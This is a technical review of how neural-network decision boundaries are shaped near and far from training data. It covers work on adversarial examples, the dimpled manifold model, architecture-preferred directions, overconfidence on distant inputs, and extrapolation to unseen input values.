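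Shamir and colleagues argue that a large slope a makes training easier because the boundary doesn't have to bend as sharply. This can't explain the slope when the data lie on a flat sheet. Every training example then has z = 0, so a has no effect on the training outputs, and the network has to learn the same g whatever a is. The argument could work for a curved manifold, where the direction perpendicular to the data at one point is a direction in which the data vary at another.

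The model also provides a possible explanation for a puzzling result from Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They altered CIFAR-10 training images slightly so that a network mistook each class for another, for example cats for deer and birds for cats. They then trained a new network on only the altered images, with the mistaken labels. None of the images labelled as cats looked like cats, yet the new network classified many unaltered cats correctly. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that the alterations added faint but predictive features of the new class, so the network could learn cat features from altered birds labelled as cats and later detect them in real cats.

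In the dimpled model, the first network's boundary passes ε below each cat and ε above every other animal. The attack moves cats down by 2ε and birds up by 2ε, so the altered cats, now labelled deer, lie ε below the old boundary, and the altered birds, now labelled cats, lie ε above it. If the new boundary also stays ε from its training examples, it ends up where the old one was. Shamir and colleagues say that this need not contradict the feature-based explanation. They leave open why the same perturbation often fools several different networks.

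### Flat and curved artificial data

The simplest experiments used SGD to train a two-layer ReLU network with 4,000 hidden units on points that lay on a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. At the training points, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input was almost perpendicular to that line or plane.

Shamir and colleagues then generated artificial images, each made of 3,072 numbers computed from 128 random ones. A linear rule on the 128 numbers determined the class. After training, they took a single attack step from each of 100 new images and divided the step's length by the length of its projection onto the manifold. This ratio is 1 if the step stays within the manifold and about √(3,072/128) = 4.9 if the step's direction is random.

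When the mapping from 128 to 3,072 numbers was linear, the average ratio was 1.0001. When it also included functions that curve the manifold, the average ratio was 32.8 for trigonometric functions and 18.1 for polynomials. Those steps were about 2 and 3 degrees from perpendicular, far closer than a random direction would be.

The linear result is surprising because the subspace theorem predicts that the initial weights will produce a slope in the 2,944 empty directions. Shamir and colleagues explain that a linear problem gives the network no advantage in leaving the subspace. That alone wouldn't remove the initial weights, but weight decay can. With the settings from their synthetic experiments (a step size of 0.02 and weight decay of 0.01), each step multiplies the frozen part of the weights by 0.9998, so 96% of it remains after 200 steps but only 2% after 20,000.

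If the images curve through most of the 3,072 dimensions, training changes the weights in all of those directions, so the steep slope perpendicular to the data is probably learned rather than left over from the initial weights. The dimpled manifold model therefore differs from the explanation based on weights that training leaves unchanged, even though both put the boundary close to the data.

### Distances on and off an estimated image manifold

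No one knows the exact manifold of real images, so Shamir and colleagues estimated it with autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Changing each number slightly and reconstructing again gives the directions along the manifold near that image.

They then ran PGD three times on each test image, measuring distance in ℓ2. One attack could move in any direction, one only along the estimated manifold, and one only perpendicular to it. *The dimpled Manifold Model*, another version of the paper, gives the average distances in the first three distance columns below. The last column gives the calculated distance to the boundary in a random subspace with as many dimensions as the manifold.

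| Data set | Manifold dimensions | Any direction | Off the manifold | On the manifold | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 0.97 |

Preventing the attack from moving along the manifold barely lengthened the perturbation, but restricting it to the manifold made the perturbation four to six times longer. To turn a 7 into a 9, the on-manifold attack drew a loop at the top of the digit, while the off-manifold attack added cloudy noise around it.

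The last column weakens the interpretation. If the output is roughly linear near an image, the distance to the boundary within a subspace is the size of the output divided by the length of the gradient's projection onto that subspace. A k-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction k/n of the squared length of a random gradient in n dimensions, so the distance within it is about √(n/k) times the shortest distance in any direction. A network whose gradients pointed in random directions would therefore also have a boundary much closer off the manifold, because nearly all directions are off it.

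On MNIST, the boundary was about twice as close along the manifold as in a random subspace of the same size. It was also slightly closer along the manifold on ImageNet, but further away on CIFAR-10. The on-manifold distance for CIFAR-10 may be too large, because the published settings imply that the attack moved in steps of 1.2, which is coarse for an average distance of 1.87.

In a separate experiment, Shamir and colleagues projected ordinary adversarial perturbations onto the manifold. The ratios of full length to projected length were 3.68 for MNIST, 5.59 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for ImageNet, compared with 7, 4.9 and 6.5 for random vectors. Multiplying the shortest distances by the measured ratios gives 3.7, 1.7 and 0.82, close to the on-manifold distances in the table. The projected perturbations had 8%, 4% and 2% of the full perturbation's effect on the scores, about what a linear function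 would give. The real images therefore did not show the strong preference for perpendicular directions seen on curved artificial data.

The estimated manifolds are also rough. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance between test images and their reconstructions of 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, much larger than the distance from the images to the boundary. Their reported mean squared errors imply smaller distances, about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, but those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still exceed the distance to the boundary. The boundary is certainly close to the images, but these numbers don't establish that it follows the autoencoder's surface.

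To test the two phases of training, Shamir and colleagues relabeled CIFAR-10 images by whether their original class number was odd or even. After every epoch, they measured the average distance from 100 images to the boundary. It fell in the early epochs and then stayed about the same, as the model predicts. But the attack used to measure distance could move images in any direction, so the result doesn't show whether the boundary moved closer along the manifold or in directions off it.

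*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that the boundary is close because each class region extends in nearly every dimension of image space. It estimates that the images a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images vary in about 20. If so, a dog image would lie near the cat region whether or not the boundary follows a sheet.

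### Distances within small subspaces

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define an input's margin in a subspace as the length of the shortest perturbation within that subspace that changes the predicted class. They estimate it with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves the input to where that approximation changes class. They restrict the attack's steps to the subspace so that it estimates the distance to the boundary in those directions alone.

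They first tested the method on artificial data with 100 dimensions. One direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained noise with standard deviation 1. They rotated the data randomly so that the useful direction didn't coincide with an input coordinate. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers classified all test points correctly, with these median distances:

| Search space | Median distance |
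|---|---|
| The useful direction | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 102 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the whole space | 27.9 |

The network is much less sensitive to noise directions than to the useful one. But the measured distance to the boundary also depends heavily on the size of the search space. In the noise directions, it grew from 12.4 when the search covered 99 dimensions to 102 when it covered 3. If the gradient were spread evenly across those directions, the distance would have grown only to about 71. The subspace drawn at random from the whole space gives a smaller distance because it overlaps slightly with the useful direction.

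For images, they used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of patterns, called frequencies, that range from smooth to finely striped. They measured the distance to the boundary within small blocks of neighbouring frequencies. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even across frequencies.

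To test whether the data or the architecture caused this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained the networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the pattern largely reversed, though the new distances did not exactly mirror the old ones. The data therefore determined much of the pattern, but perhaps not all of it.

### Removing a feature makes the boundary recede

CIFAR-10 allowed a more direct test, because networks trained on it respond to high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequencies, which left no data in three quarters of all directions. They then trained a DenseNet-121, a deep convolutional network, on these images. Its boundary was far from the test images in the high-frequency blocks. In the highest block, it was at least 5.05 away for 95% of them.

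The same thing happened when they took a network already trained on normal CIFAR-10 images and trained it for a few more epochs on the filtered ones. The boundary moved farther away in high-frequency directions, even though the filtered images had no content in those directions. In a fully connected network trained by SGD without weight decay, the first-layer weights in such directions would not have changed. But the small patches that a convolutional filter takes in still vary in every direction, so training can change how the filter responds to high frequencies.

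The accuracy results were also consistent with this. A normally trained network classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, whereas a network trained on filtered images lost only about 3 percentage points on unfiltered ones. That small loss reflects the effect of natural high-frequency content, which an attacker can replace with something more harmful.

In other experiments, small shifts in the training data changed which directions the network ignored. Along one direction, the two classes alternated at intervals of 10, so separating them required many parallel boundaries. Along another, one class was at +ε and the other at −ε, so a single flat boundary could separate them. The remaining 98 directions contained noise.

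When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern and was almost invariant to the direction with the small difference. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the flat boundary. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, and different random seeds gave the same result. The flat boundary can be much closer to the data than the alternating one, which allows a distance of about 5. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries for which a straight line between two points of the same class stays within that class's region.

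Moving a few training images was enough to change the boundary near them. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted 100 training images by the perturbations that had fooled it. They kept the correct labels and trained the network further. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the directions of the shifts but changed much less around 1,000 other images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

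Adversarial training uses the same sensitivity on every image. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency, but the boundary moved away from the images most in high-frequency directions. So training on changes in one set of directions can remove the network's response to changes in orthogonal directions.

### How far the two findings agree

Both groups measured a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which suggests that their results describe different aspects of similar boundaries. Shamir and colleagues searched nearly 147,000 off-manifold dimensions. One ImageNet illustration in *Hold me tight!* uses 8 × 8 blocks of frequencies, each containing 64 of the 50,176 frequencies. Even if the network were equally sensitive to all frequencies, the boundary would be √(50,176/64) = 28 times further away within one block than in the steepest direction. The boundary can therefore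 be far away within individual blocks and still be reached by a very short perturbation spread over many of them.

The same caution applies to the filtered CIFAR-10 images. If the boundary were at a distance of 5 in each of 25 perpendicular blocks, and the output changed linearly, the boundary would be at a distance of 1 when all the blocks were searched together. Attacking the whole high-frequency subspace at once would be a better test of whether the network ignores it.

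The groups also divide the directions differently. An off-manifold perturbation can consist mostly of low frequencies, because most combinations of smooth patterns don't look like natural images either. Shamir and colleagues point out that ℓ2 perturbations tend to follow an object's outline, especially its edges. An autoencoder that compresses an image to 128 numbers discards fine detail, some of which may help with classification. This could explain why CIFAR-10 stands out in both studies, since networks trained on it use high-frequency features and the estimated manifold may leave many of them out.

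The data can also vary along "useless" directions. In the 100-dimensional experiment, the noise had standard deviation 1 in each of them, so training pushed the network to ignore changes there, which the training loss doesn't do in a data-free direction.

The initial weights and weight decay probably contributed to the MNIST result. Shamir and colleagues trained the fully connected classifier for 40 epochs with a batch size of 200, a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0001. If black pixels entered the network as zeros, the weights on pixels that were black in every training image received no gradient from the loss. Weight decay would have shrunk those weights by only about 1.2% over the 12,000 training steps, so they would have stayed close to their initial values, and the off-manifold attack could use them. The artificial data in *Hold me tight!* leaves no comparable weights without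 a gradient, because noise fills every dimension that the class signal doesn't.

A fairer comparison would search equally large spaces in one network: directions along the data manifold, random directions perpendicular to it, and blocks of frequencies. Repeating this comparison with several initialisation scales and strengths of weight decay would separate the effects of training from those of initialisation.

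### Directions that an architecture prefers

The swapped-frequency experiment did not rule out that the architecture influences the boundary, and the same group found a strong influence in simpler data. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on 32 × 32-pixel images whose class depended on whether a single striped pattern was added or subtracted. Every other direction contained noise. A linear classifier can solve this task whatever the pattern's frequency.

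The networks did well only for some frequencies, even with 10,000 training images. For the other frequencies, most networks still reached nearly 100% training accuracy but failed on new images. DenseNet, one of the largest networks tested, succeeded on only a few patterns, and logistic regression did better.

Pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values and reduce the resolution, caused much of the difference. Averaging pairs of neighbouring pixels turns an alternating pattern of +1 and −1 into zeros, so later layers can't use it. Less extreme patterns are weakened but survive, though the reduced resolution mixes them with noise from other frequencies. Pooling can slow training even when it loses no information, because the noise in strongly transmitted directions limits the usable step size. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, the networks performed about equally well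 at all frequencies.

An architecture's neural anisotropy directions are its preferred directions, ranked from most to least preferred. To find them without training, researchers initialise the network many times and calculate the gradient of its output with respect to the input. The preferred directions are those in which these gradients tend to be largest. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) used a related method, based on how the input gradient changes with the weights, and found no significant difference between directions calculated at a blank input and directions averaged over the data.

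When several directions separate the classes, this preference also affects how the boundary tilts. In *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021), the tilt in LeNet, a small convolutional network, and in ResNet-18 depended on how these directions ranked. Both networks seemed to rely on a highly ranked direction even when it gave a smaller margin. The rank made no apparent difference for a fully connected network.

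### Two circles in a high-dimensional space

Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, extended this work to curved boundaries. They arranged two classes as concentric circles in a plane, varied the plane's orientation in a high-dimensional input space, and filled the other directions with noise. A sufficiently wide fully connected network can learn to separate the circles in any plane, but a standard ResNet-18 seldom generalised when the plane was chosen at random.

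They then compared two planes that shared one axis, a direction ResNet-18 preferred. When the second axis was also a preferred direction, the network learned a circular boundary and classified new points correctly. Otherwise, it missed the signal along that axis and fit the training points using noise in other directions. This limits the claim in *Hold me tight!* that networks ignore useless directions, because the boundary can bend along noise if the architecture makes the useful direction hard to learn.

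Movahedi and colleagues describe the preference with a matrix they call the average geometry,

G = E[∇ₓN(x) ∇ₓN(x)ᵀ].

Here ∇ₓN(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and the average is over initialisations, training batches and random inputs. A large value of vᵀGv for a unit vector v means moving an input along v tends to change the output a lot. For a newly initialised fully connected ReLU network, G is proportional to the identity matrix, so the output is on average equally sensitive to every direction. For a newly initialised convolutional network with pooling, vᵀGv differs greatly between directions.

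They also analyse how this matrix, G, starts to change under gradient descent with infinitely small steps and squared error. Let S be the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs, which measures how much the data vary in each direction. For a wide two-layer ReLU network with high-dimensional inputs, the initial change in G is approximately proportional to S. For a wide linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and global average pooling, it is approximately proportional to GSG.

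G appears twice in the second formula, so the change is much smaller in directions where the initial response is weak. Suppose the data vary equally along two directions that don't interact, and G is 1 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The change is then 100 times smaller along the second. The formula for fully connected networks also fits the frozen-weight result. If the training inputs are all zero along a direction, S is zero there, so the training data produce no change and the initial slope remains.

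Movahedi and colleagues' geometric invariance hypothesis is that the same restriction continues throughout training and holds for other architectures. To test it, they relabelled the CIFAR-10 images using rules that depended on a single direction. They trained LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer until each fitted all its training examples. Test accuracy was lower for directions that were weaker in GSG, and it fell more sharply for quadratic and sinusoidal rules than for linear ones.

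The architecture can reverse the preference for simple features. In another artificial data set, one direction separated the classes linearly, while two others together separated them by distance from the centre. When the linear feature lay in a preferred direction, the networks used it. As the researchers moved it into less preferred directions, the networks relied more on distance from the centre, although this required a more complicated boundary.

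These experiments measured accuracy on new data, so they don't show how far an attacker would need to move an input to cross the boundary. Movahedi and colleagues also removed normalisation layers from the ResNet-18 and the vision transformer in their CIFAR-10 tests, because normalisation makes G difficult to calculate. Their theory covers gradient descent, and they leave other optimisers to future work. Adam could change the weak directions faster by enlarging small gradients, but it is not known whether this would let a ResNet-18 learn the circles in an unfavourable plane.

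## Inputs far from the training data, and an input that never varied in training

Near the training data, the decision boundary depends on the data, the architecture and the initial weights. Far from the data, a ReLU network's output takes a simple form, and after SGD training the initial weights alone can determine the predicted class.

Take a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, and move an input x₀ in a direction v at right angles to the training span. At distance t, the sum at hidden unit i is

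wᵢ·x₀ + t(wᵢ·v).

Once t is larger than |wᵢ·x₀|/|wᵢ·v| for every unit, the sign of wᵢ·v decides whether the unit is active. From then on,

N(x₀ + tv) = t Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·v) + C,

where C is the sum of uᵢ(wᵢ·x₀) over the units with positive wᵢ·v. C depends on x₀ and on training, but it doesn't grow with t. The class far out along v is therefore the sign of the sum that multiplies t.

If SGD trained only the first layer, without weight decay, each wᵢ·v still has its initial value, because all the updates lie in the training span. The sum then equals the untrained network's output for the input v. Every x₀ ends up in the same class far enough along v, and the training inputs and their labels don't affect which class that is.

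### An example with three hidden units

Suppose the training points are (2, 0) with label +1 and (−2, 0) with label −1, so the second coordinate is always zero. A network with three hidden units might train as follows:

| Unit | Output weight | Weights before training | Weights after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | (0.2, 0.3) | (1.2, 0.3) |
| 2 | −1 | (−0.1, 0.5) | (−1.9, 0.5) |
| 3 | +1 | (0.1, −0.4) | (1.1, −0.4) |

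The trained network outputs 4.6 at (2, 0) and −3.8 at (−2, 0), so it classifies both points correctly. As the input moves straight up, units 1 and 2 are eventually active, and the output changes by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 per unit of distance. As the input moves straight down, only unit 3 remains active, and the output rises by 0.4 per unit of distance. The network therefore assigns all points far above the axis to class −1 and all points far below it to class +1.

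As the input moves up from (2, 0), unit 3 switches off at a height of 5.5 and unit 2 switches on at 7.6. Above that, the output at height t is 6.2 − 0.2t, so the class changes at a height of 31. As the input moves down from (−2, 0), the class changes at a height of −6.7. If we swapped the two labels and retrained, the classes on the axis would swap, but those far above and below it would not.

Longer training moves the change of class farther from the data but does not remove it. The outputs on the data grow logarithmically, so ten times as many steps would move the crossing above (2, 0) from 31 to about 48, and the slope would still be −0.2.

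Training the second layer lets the data influence the distant class. The values wᵢ·v stay frozen, but SGD changes the output weights that multiply them. If training on another data set doubled unit 1's output weight and left unit 2's at −1, the upward slope would be 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the region far above the axis would switch to class +1. The distant class still wouldn't depend on x₀.

Weight decay under SGD multiplies all the frozen parts by the same factor, so it shrinks the slope without changing its sign. If 2% of the frozen parts remain and the trained weights are as before, the crossing above (2, 0) moves from 31 to 1,550, so the input keeps the class of its starting point at any practical distance. L2 regularisation inside Adam removes a similar amount from each unused weight instead of a similar fraction, so in a network with more units it can also change the slope's sign.

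Without weight decay, Adam gives the same result as SGD in this example because the direction with no training data is an input axis. If the data line were tilted relative to the axes, Adam would generally change wᵢ·v during training, and the class predicted far from the data could depend on the training data.

### Confidence close to certainty

The same linear growth makes the network confident. In the example, the logistic model's confidence in class −1 passes 99.9% at a height of about 66 above (2, 0), where there is no training data.

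Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every input, a ReLU network's confidence in one class tends to 1 as the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. This holds for networks of any depth, including convolutional ones. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. Scaling an input moves it along a straight ray, which can't leave a convex region and come back, so it eventually stays in one region. There, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the class whose score rises fastest grows without limit. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the final region.

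The effect doesn't require frozen weights, and it occurs whichever optimiser trained the network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only makes the effect start farther from the training data.

Hein and colleagues tested this on four image data sets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNets on the others, all with weight decay of 0.0005. They measured the average confidence on smoothed noise images. In a separate test, they multiplied images of uniform noise by a factor α, which they increased until the confidence reached 99.9%.

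| Training data | Optimiser | Confidence, test images | Confidence, smoothed noise | Median α for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | SGD with momentum | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD with momentum | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD with momentum | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

The optimiser changed along with the data set and the architecture, so the table can't show what difference it made.

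Most of the enlarged images are not valid, because their pixel values exceed 1. But when the researchers clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem applies only to unbounded inputs, but its construction can also be used to find valid images on which the networks are overconfident.

Their remedy trains the network to give all classes equal probability on noise images that an attack has altered to raise the network's confidence. This increased the median α to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST and to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Changing the architecture can remove the problem altogether. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a 2023 follow-up, adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates the original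 ones far from the data.

### How soon the output becomes linear

Knowing that a final region exists doesn't tell us how far out it begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* for networks that predict a number instead of a class. They analysed very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained on squared error by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where the weights barely move from their initial values. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

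In experiments, the output became linear almost immediately outside the training data. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on simple functions of up to eight inputs: quadratics, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they chose 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to the network's outputs, starting at the edge of the training data. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation.

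These networks therefore fail to continue a quadratic function beyond the training range, even when they fit it well within that range. They can continue a linear function, but only if the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues prove that very wide networks can do so when the data cover every direction. When they fixed one input at 0.1 throughout training and varied it at test time, the errors became much larger.

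The experiments used both SGD and Adam, but the results are pooled. Either optimiser could have produced many exceptions to the straight-line pattern only if it accounted for a small part of the pooled results.

### Drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a seemingly opposite pattern, in which the networks' outputs often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier trained on cross-entropy, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

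They used eight data sets of images and text. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin photographs from other countries and product reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The better the classifier did, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant guess.

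Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a number together with its uncertainty, to rule out the possibility that networks look less confident on unfamiliar inputs only because their scores shrink towards zero. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted uncertainty rose towards the value appropriate for a constant guess.

In the trained networks, the later weight matrices responded mainly to a few directions, and familiar inputs produced hidden values that lay largely along those directions. Unfamiliar inputs produced hidden values that were less well aligned, so the signal weakened from layer to layer, leaving mainly the contribution of the bias terms. When Kang and colleagues replaced the hidden values at a late layer with zeros, the biases alone gave an output close to the constant guess. The signal weakened in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

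The drift had exceptions. Adversarial MNIST images produced larger hidden values than the originals, and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, the outputs drifted toward the constant guess when the images were blurred, but not when they contained scattered noisy pixels. The age estimates rose with the noise, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

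As in Hein and colleagues' experiments, the optimiser varied with the data set. The CIFAR-10, ImageNet and BREEDS networks used SGD with momentum, those for MNIST, furniture, skin images and faces used Adam, and the text model used AdamW. The drift appeared under all three optimisers, including in several Adam runs without weight decay, so it doesn't seem to depend on a particular optimiser or on weight decay.

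A standard classifier has to name a class even when its probabilities are close to the class frequencies, so a constant guess isn't automatically cautious. Kang and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is −3.5, so a network whose predictions move towards the averages will abstain. In their tests, the network abstained more often as the images became less familiar.

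### Which inputs produce which behaviour

The findings are compatible because one depends on the length of the input and the other mainly on its direction. The two-layer network with 784 inputs from earlier sections shows both effects. Training doesn't change the network's output for an input orthogonal to the training span. If the input's coordinates have size 1, the output typically has a magnitude of about 0.7, which corresponds to 67% confidence, not far from an even guess. Multiplying the input by ten raises the magnitude to about 7 and the confidence to 99.9%.

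Kang and colleagues studied inputs of roughly ordinary size that activate the network weakly. Hein and colleagues kept each input's direction fixed and increased its length until even a weak response became large. Hein and colleagues' MNIST network showed both effects. Its average confidence was only 46% on smoothed noise of normal brightness, but 99.9% on uniform noise scaled up by a median factor of 1.5.

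An adversarial perturbation avoids the drift without making the input much longer, because the attacker chooses a direction in which the network's output changes quickly. The frozen initial weights can create such directions, because they make the output much steeper in one data-free direction than in a typical one. A network can therefore give nearly constant outputs for random unfamiliar inputs and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

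The argument about distant rays does not apply to a network whose first operation rescales every input to a standard length, because multiplying an image by ten does not change such a network's output.

### Why the weight on a constant input still trains

An input can also be unfamiliar because one of its coordinates takes a value that never occurred in training. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose input coordinates are each +1 or −1. In the simplest version of their problem, one coordinate, xₖ, is +1 in every training example and −1 at test time.

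This input behaves like the pixel that is white in every image, so its weight wₖ into a hidden unit always has the same gradient as the unit's bias b. SGD changes both by the same amount, so the difference wₖ − b stays constant. If we treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1, the direction with no training data raises xₖ and lowers the extra input equally.

Without decay, Adam preserves the same difference, because it gives identical steps to two weights with identical gradient histories. If the constant is instead 0.1, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the gradient on wₖ is a tenth of the gradient on b. SGD therefore moves wₖ a tenth as far as b, while Adam moves both about equally far if ε is negligible.

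Changing xₖ from 1 to −1 subtracts 2wₖ from the unit's sum. What happens at test time therefore depends on how much of the constant part of the function training has stored in wₖ instead of in the biases. Consider a small linear network,

f = u(wₖxₖ + b₁) + b₂,

with squared error and a target of 1 on every training example. Let u, wₖ and b₁ start at 0.01 and b₂ at zero. The gradient on b₂ is at first 100 times as large as the gradient on wₖ, because the latter is multiplied by u. Gradient descent with small steps therefore learns nearly the whole constant in b₂ and ends close to

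0.998 + 0.002xₖ.

SignGD moves all four weights at the same rate and ends close to

0.75 + 0.25xₖ.

Both functions equal 1 throughout training. When xₖ becomes −1, the first still gives about 1 and the second gives 0.49. The optimisers produce different results even though both preserve wₖ − b₁, because they divide the constant differently between the two layers.

Abbe and colleagues prove the gradient descent result, in the limit of infinitely small steps, for two kinds of linear network: diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and fully connected two-layer networks that meet a condition on the relative size of their initial weights. In both, the influence of the constant input vanishes as the scale of the initial weights goes to zero. The theorems don't cover Adam. In a four-layer linear network trained by SGD, smaller initial weights also shifted the learned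 constant into the last layer's bias.

### Minimum-degree interpolators

To describe what nonlinear networks learn, Abbe and colleagues write each function of ±1 inputs as a weighted sum of products of those inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3. Many functions fit the same training data, because removing the constant input from a product doesn't change its value on that data. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with the smallest possible sum of squared coefficients on products of the highest degree, then on those of the next highest, and so on. There is always exactly one such function.

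Take the majority vote of three inputs,

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃),

and fix x₁ at 1 during training. The minimum-degree interpolator replaces x₁ by 1 everywhere:

½(1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃).

This function is +1 if at least one of x₂ and x₃ is +1, which is the correct majority when x₁ is +1. When x₁ is −1, the majority is +1 only if both x₂ and x₃ are +1. The interpolator is therefore wrong on the two unseen inputs where x₂ and x₃ disagree, and right on the other two.

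*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a minimum-degree interpolator never depends on inputs that were fixed at 1 in training, so it can't match a target function that depends on them.

A network may also learn a mixture of the lower-degree and higher-degree solutions. Abbe and colleagues call the higher-degree share the leakage. In the majority example, if both terms containing x₁ have leakage a, the output on the unseen input (−1, 1, −1) is 1 − 2a. The correct answer is −1, so the predicted class stays wrong until a exceeds 0.5. A smaller leakage reduces the error in the output but does not move the decision boundary past this input.

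### What each architecture learned

Abbe and colleagues trained four kinds of model on three functions of 15 inputs, leaving out certain combinations of values. They trained on every remaining input and repeated each experiment ten times. One function was x₀x₁, with (x₀, x₁) = (−1, −1) left out. The minimum-degree interpolator is then x₀ + x₁ − 1, which gives −3 on the missing combination, where the true value is 1.

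| Model | Optimiser | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | SGD | Close to minimum degree |
| Transformer with attention in both directions | Adam | Close to minimum degree |
| Fully connected ReLU network, four hidden layers | SGD | Minimum degree with leakage |
| Two-layer mean-field network | SGD | Minimum degree with leakage |

A random features model is a two-layer network with fixed random hidden weights and trained output weights. When there are many inputs, the hidden units respond only weakly to high-degree products, so representing such a product requires large output weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest output weights, so it uses high-degree products only where necessary. Abbe and colleagues prove this for a class of activations as the numbers of units and inputs grow. For ReLU, the bias toward low degree is weaker. The mean-field network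 also has two layers but divides its output by the number of units, which lets its hidden weights change substantially during training.

The preference weakened under several conditions:

- Larger step sizes increased the leakage of the fully connected network. It stayed below 0.5 at every step size that allowed training, and training failed above 0.2.
- When the target used all the available inputs, the preference could disappear. With one of four inputs fixed, a Transformer almost recovered the full product of the four, but a few additional irrelevant inputs were enough to bring back the minimum-degree solution.
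- In Transformers where each position could attend only to earlier ones, the location of the fixed input mattered. Without position information, the leakage for x₀x₁ was 0.55 with x₀ fixed and about zero with x₁ fixed.

The optimiser's role in these results is unclear because the Transformers were trained with Adam and everything else with SGD. The Transformer leaked less than the fully connected network, although the small linear example might suggest that Adam should leak more. The difference in architecture could explain this, because a Transformer doesn't have a separate first-layer weight for each input. It uses the same learned code for −1 at every position, so the other inputs train the code that the fixed input uses at test time. Training the fully connected network with both optimisers, from the same starting weights and to the same loss, would separate the optimiser's effect from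 the architecture's.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of training length. The researchers trained until the loss was below 0.01, and stopped the Transformers early because their training sometimes became unstable later. For the fully connected network under SGD without decay, longer training can't change wₖ − b, but it could change how the layers share the constant.

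Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) showed in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that the preference for low degree depends partly on the inputs being binary. They proved that it holds for arbitrary real inputs in random features models if the hidden weights are very small. At the usual scale, it can fail. Transformers trained on integer inputs learned minimum-degree functions in some experiments and higher-degree ones in others.

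One of their examples again has an input x₁ fixed at 1 and a target that always equals 1. The other inputs are irrelevant but take at least three values each. A random features model with activation (1 + z)² then approaches

0.6 + 0.4x₁

as the numbers of units and inputs grow, although the constant 1 fits the data and has a lower degree. Pushkin and colleagues trace this to an additional term in the training loss, which penalises variation in the output due to the irrelevant inputs. A simulation with 15 inputs and 1,024 hidden units came close to the predicted function. At x₁ = −1, that function gives 0.2, although every training label was 1.

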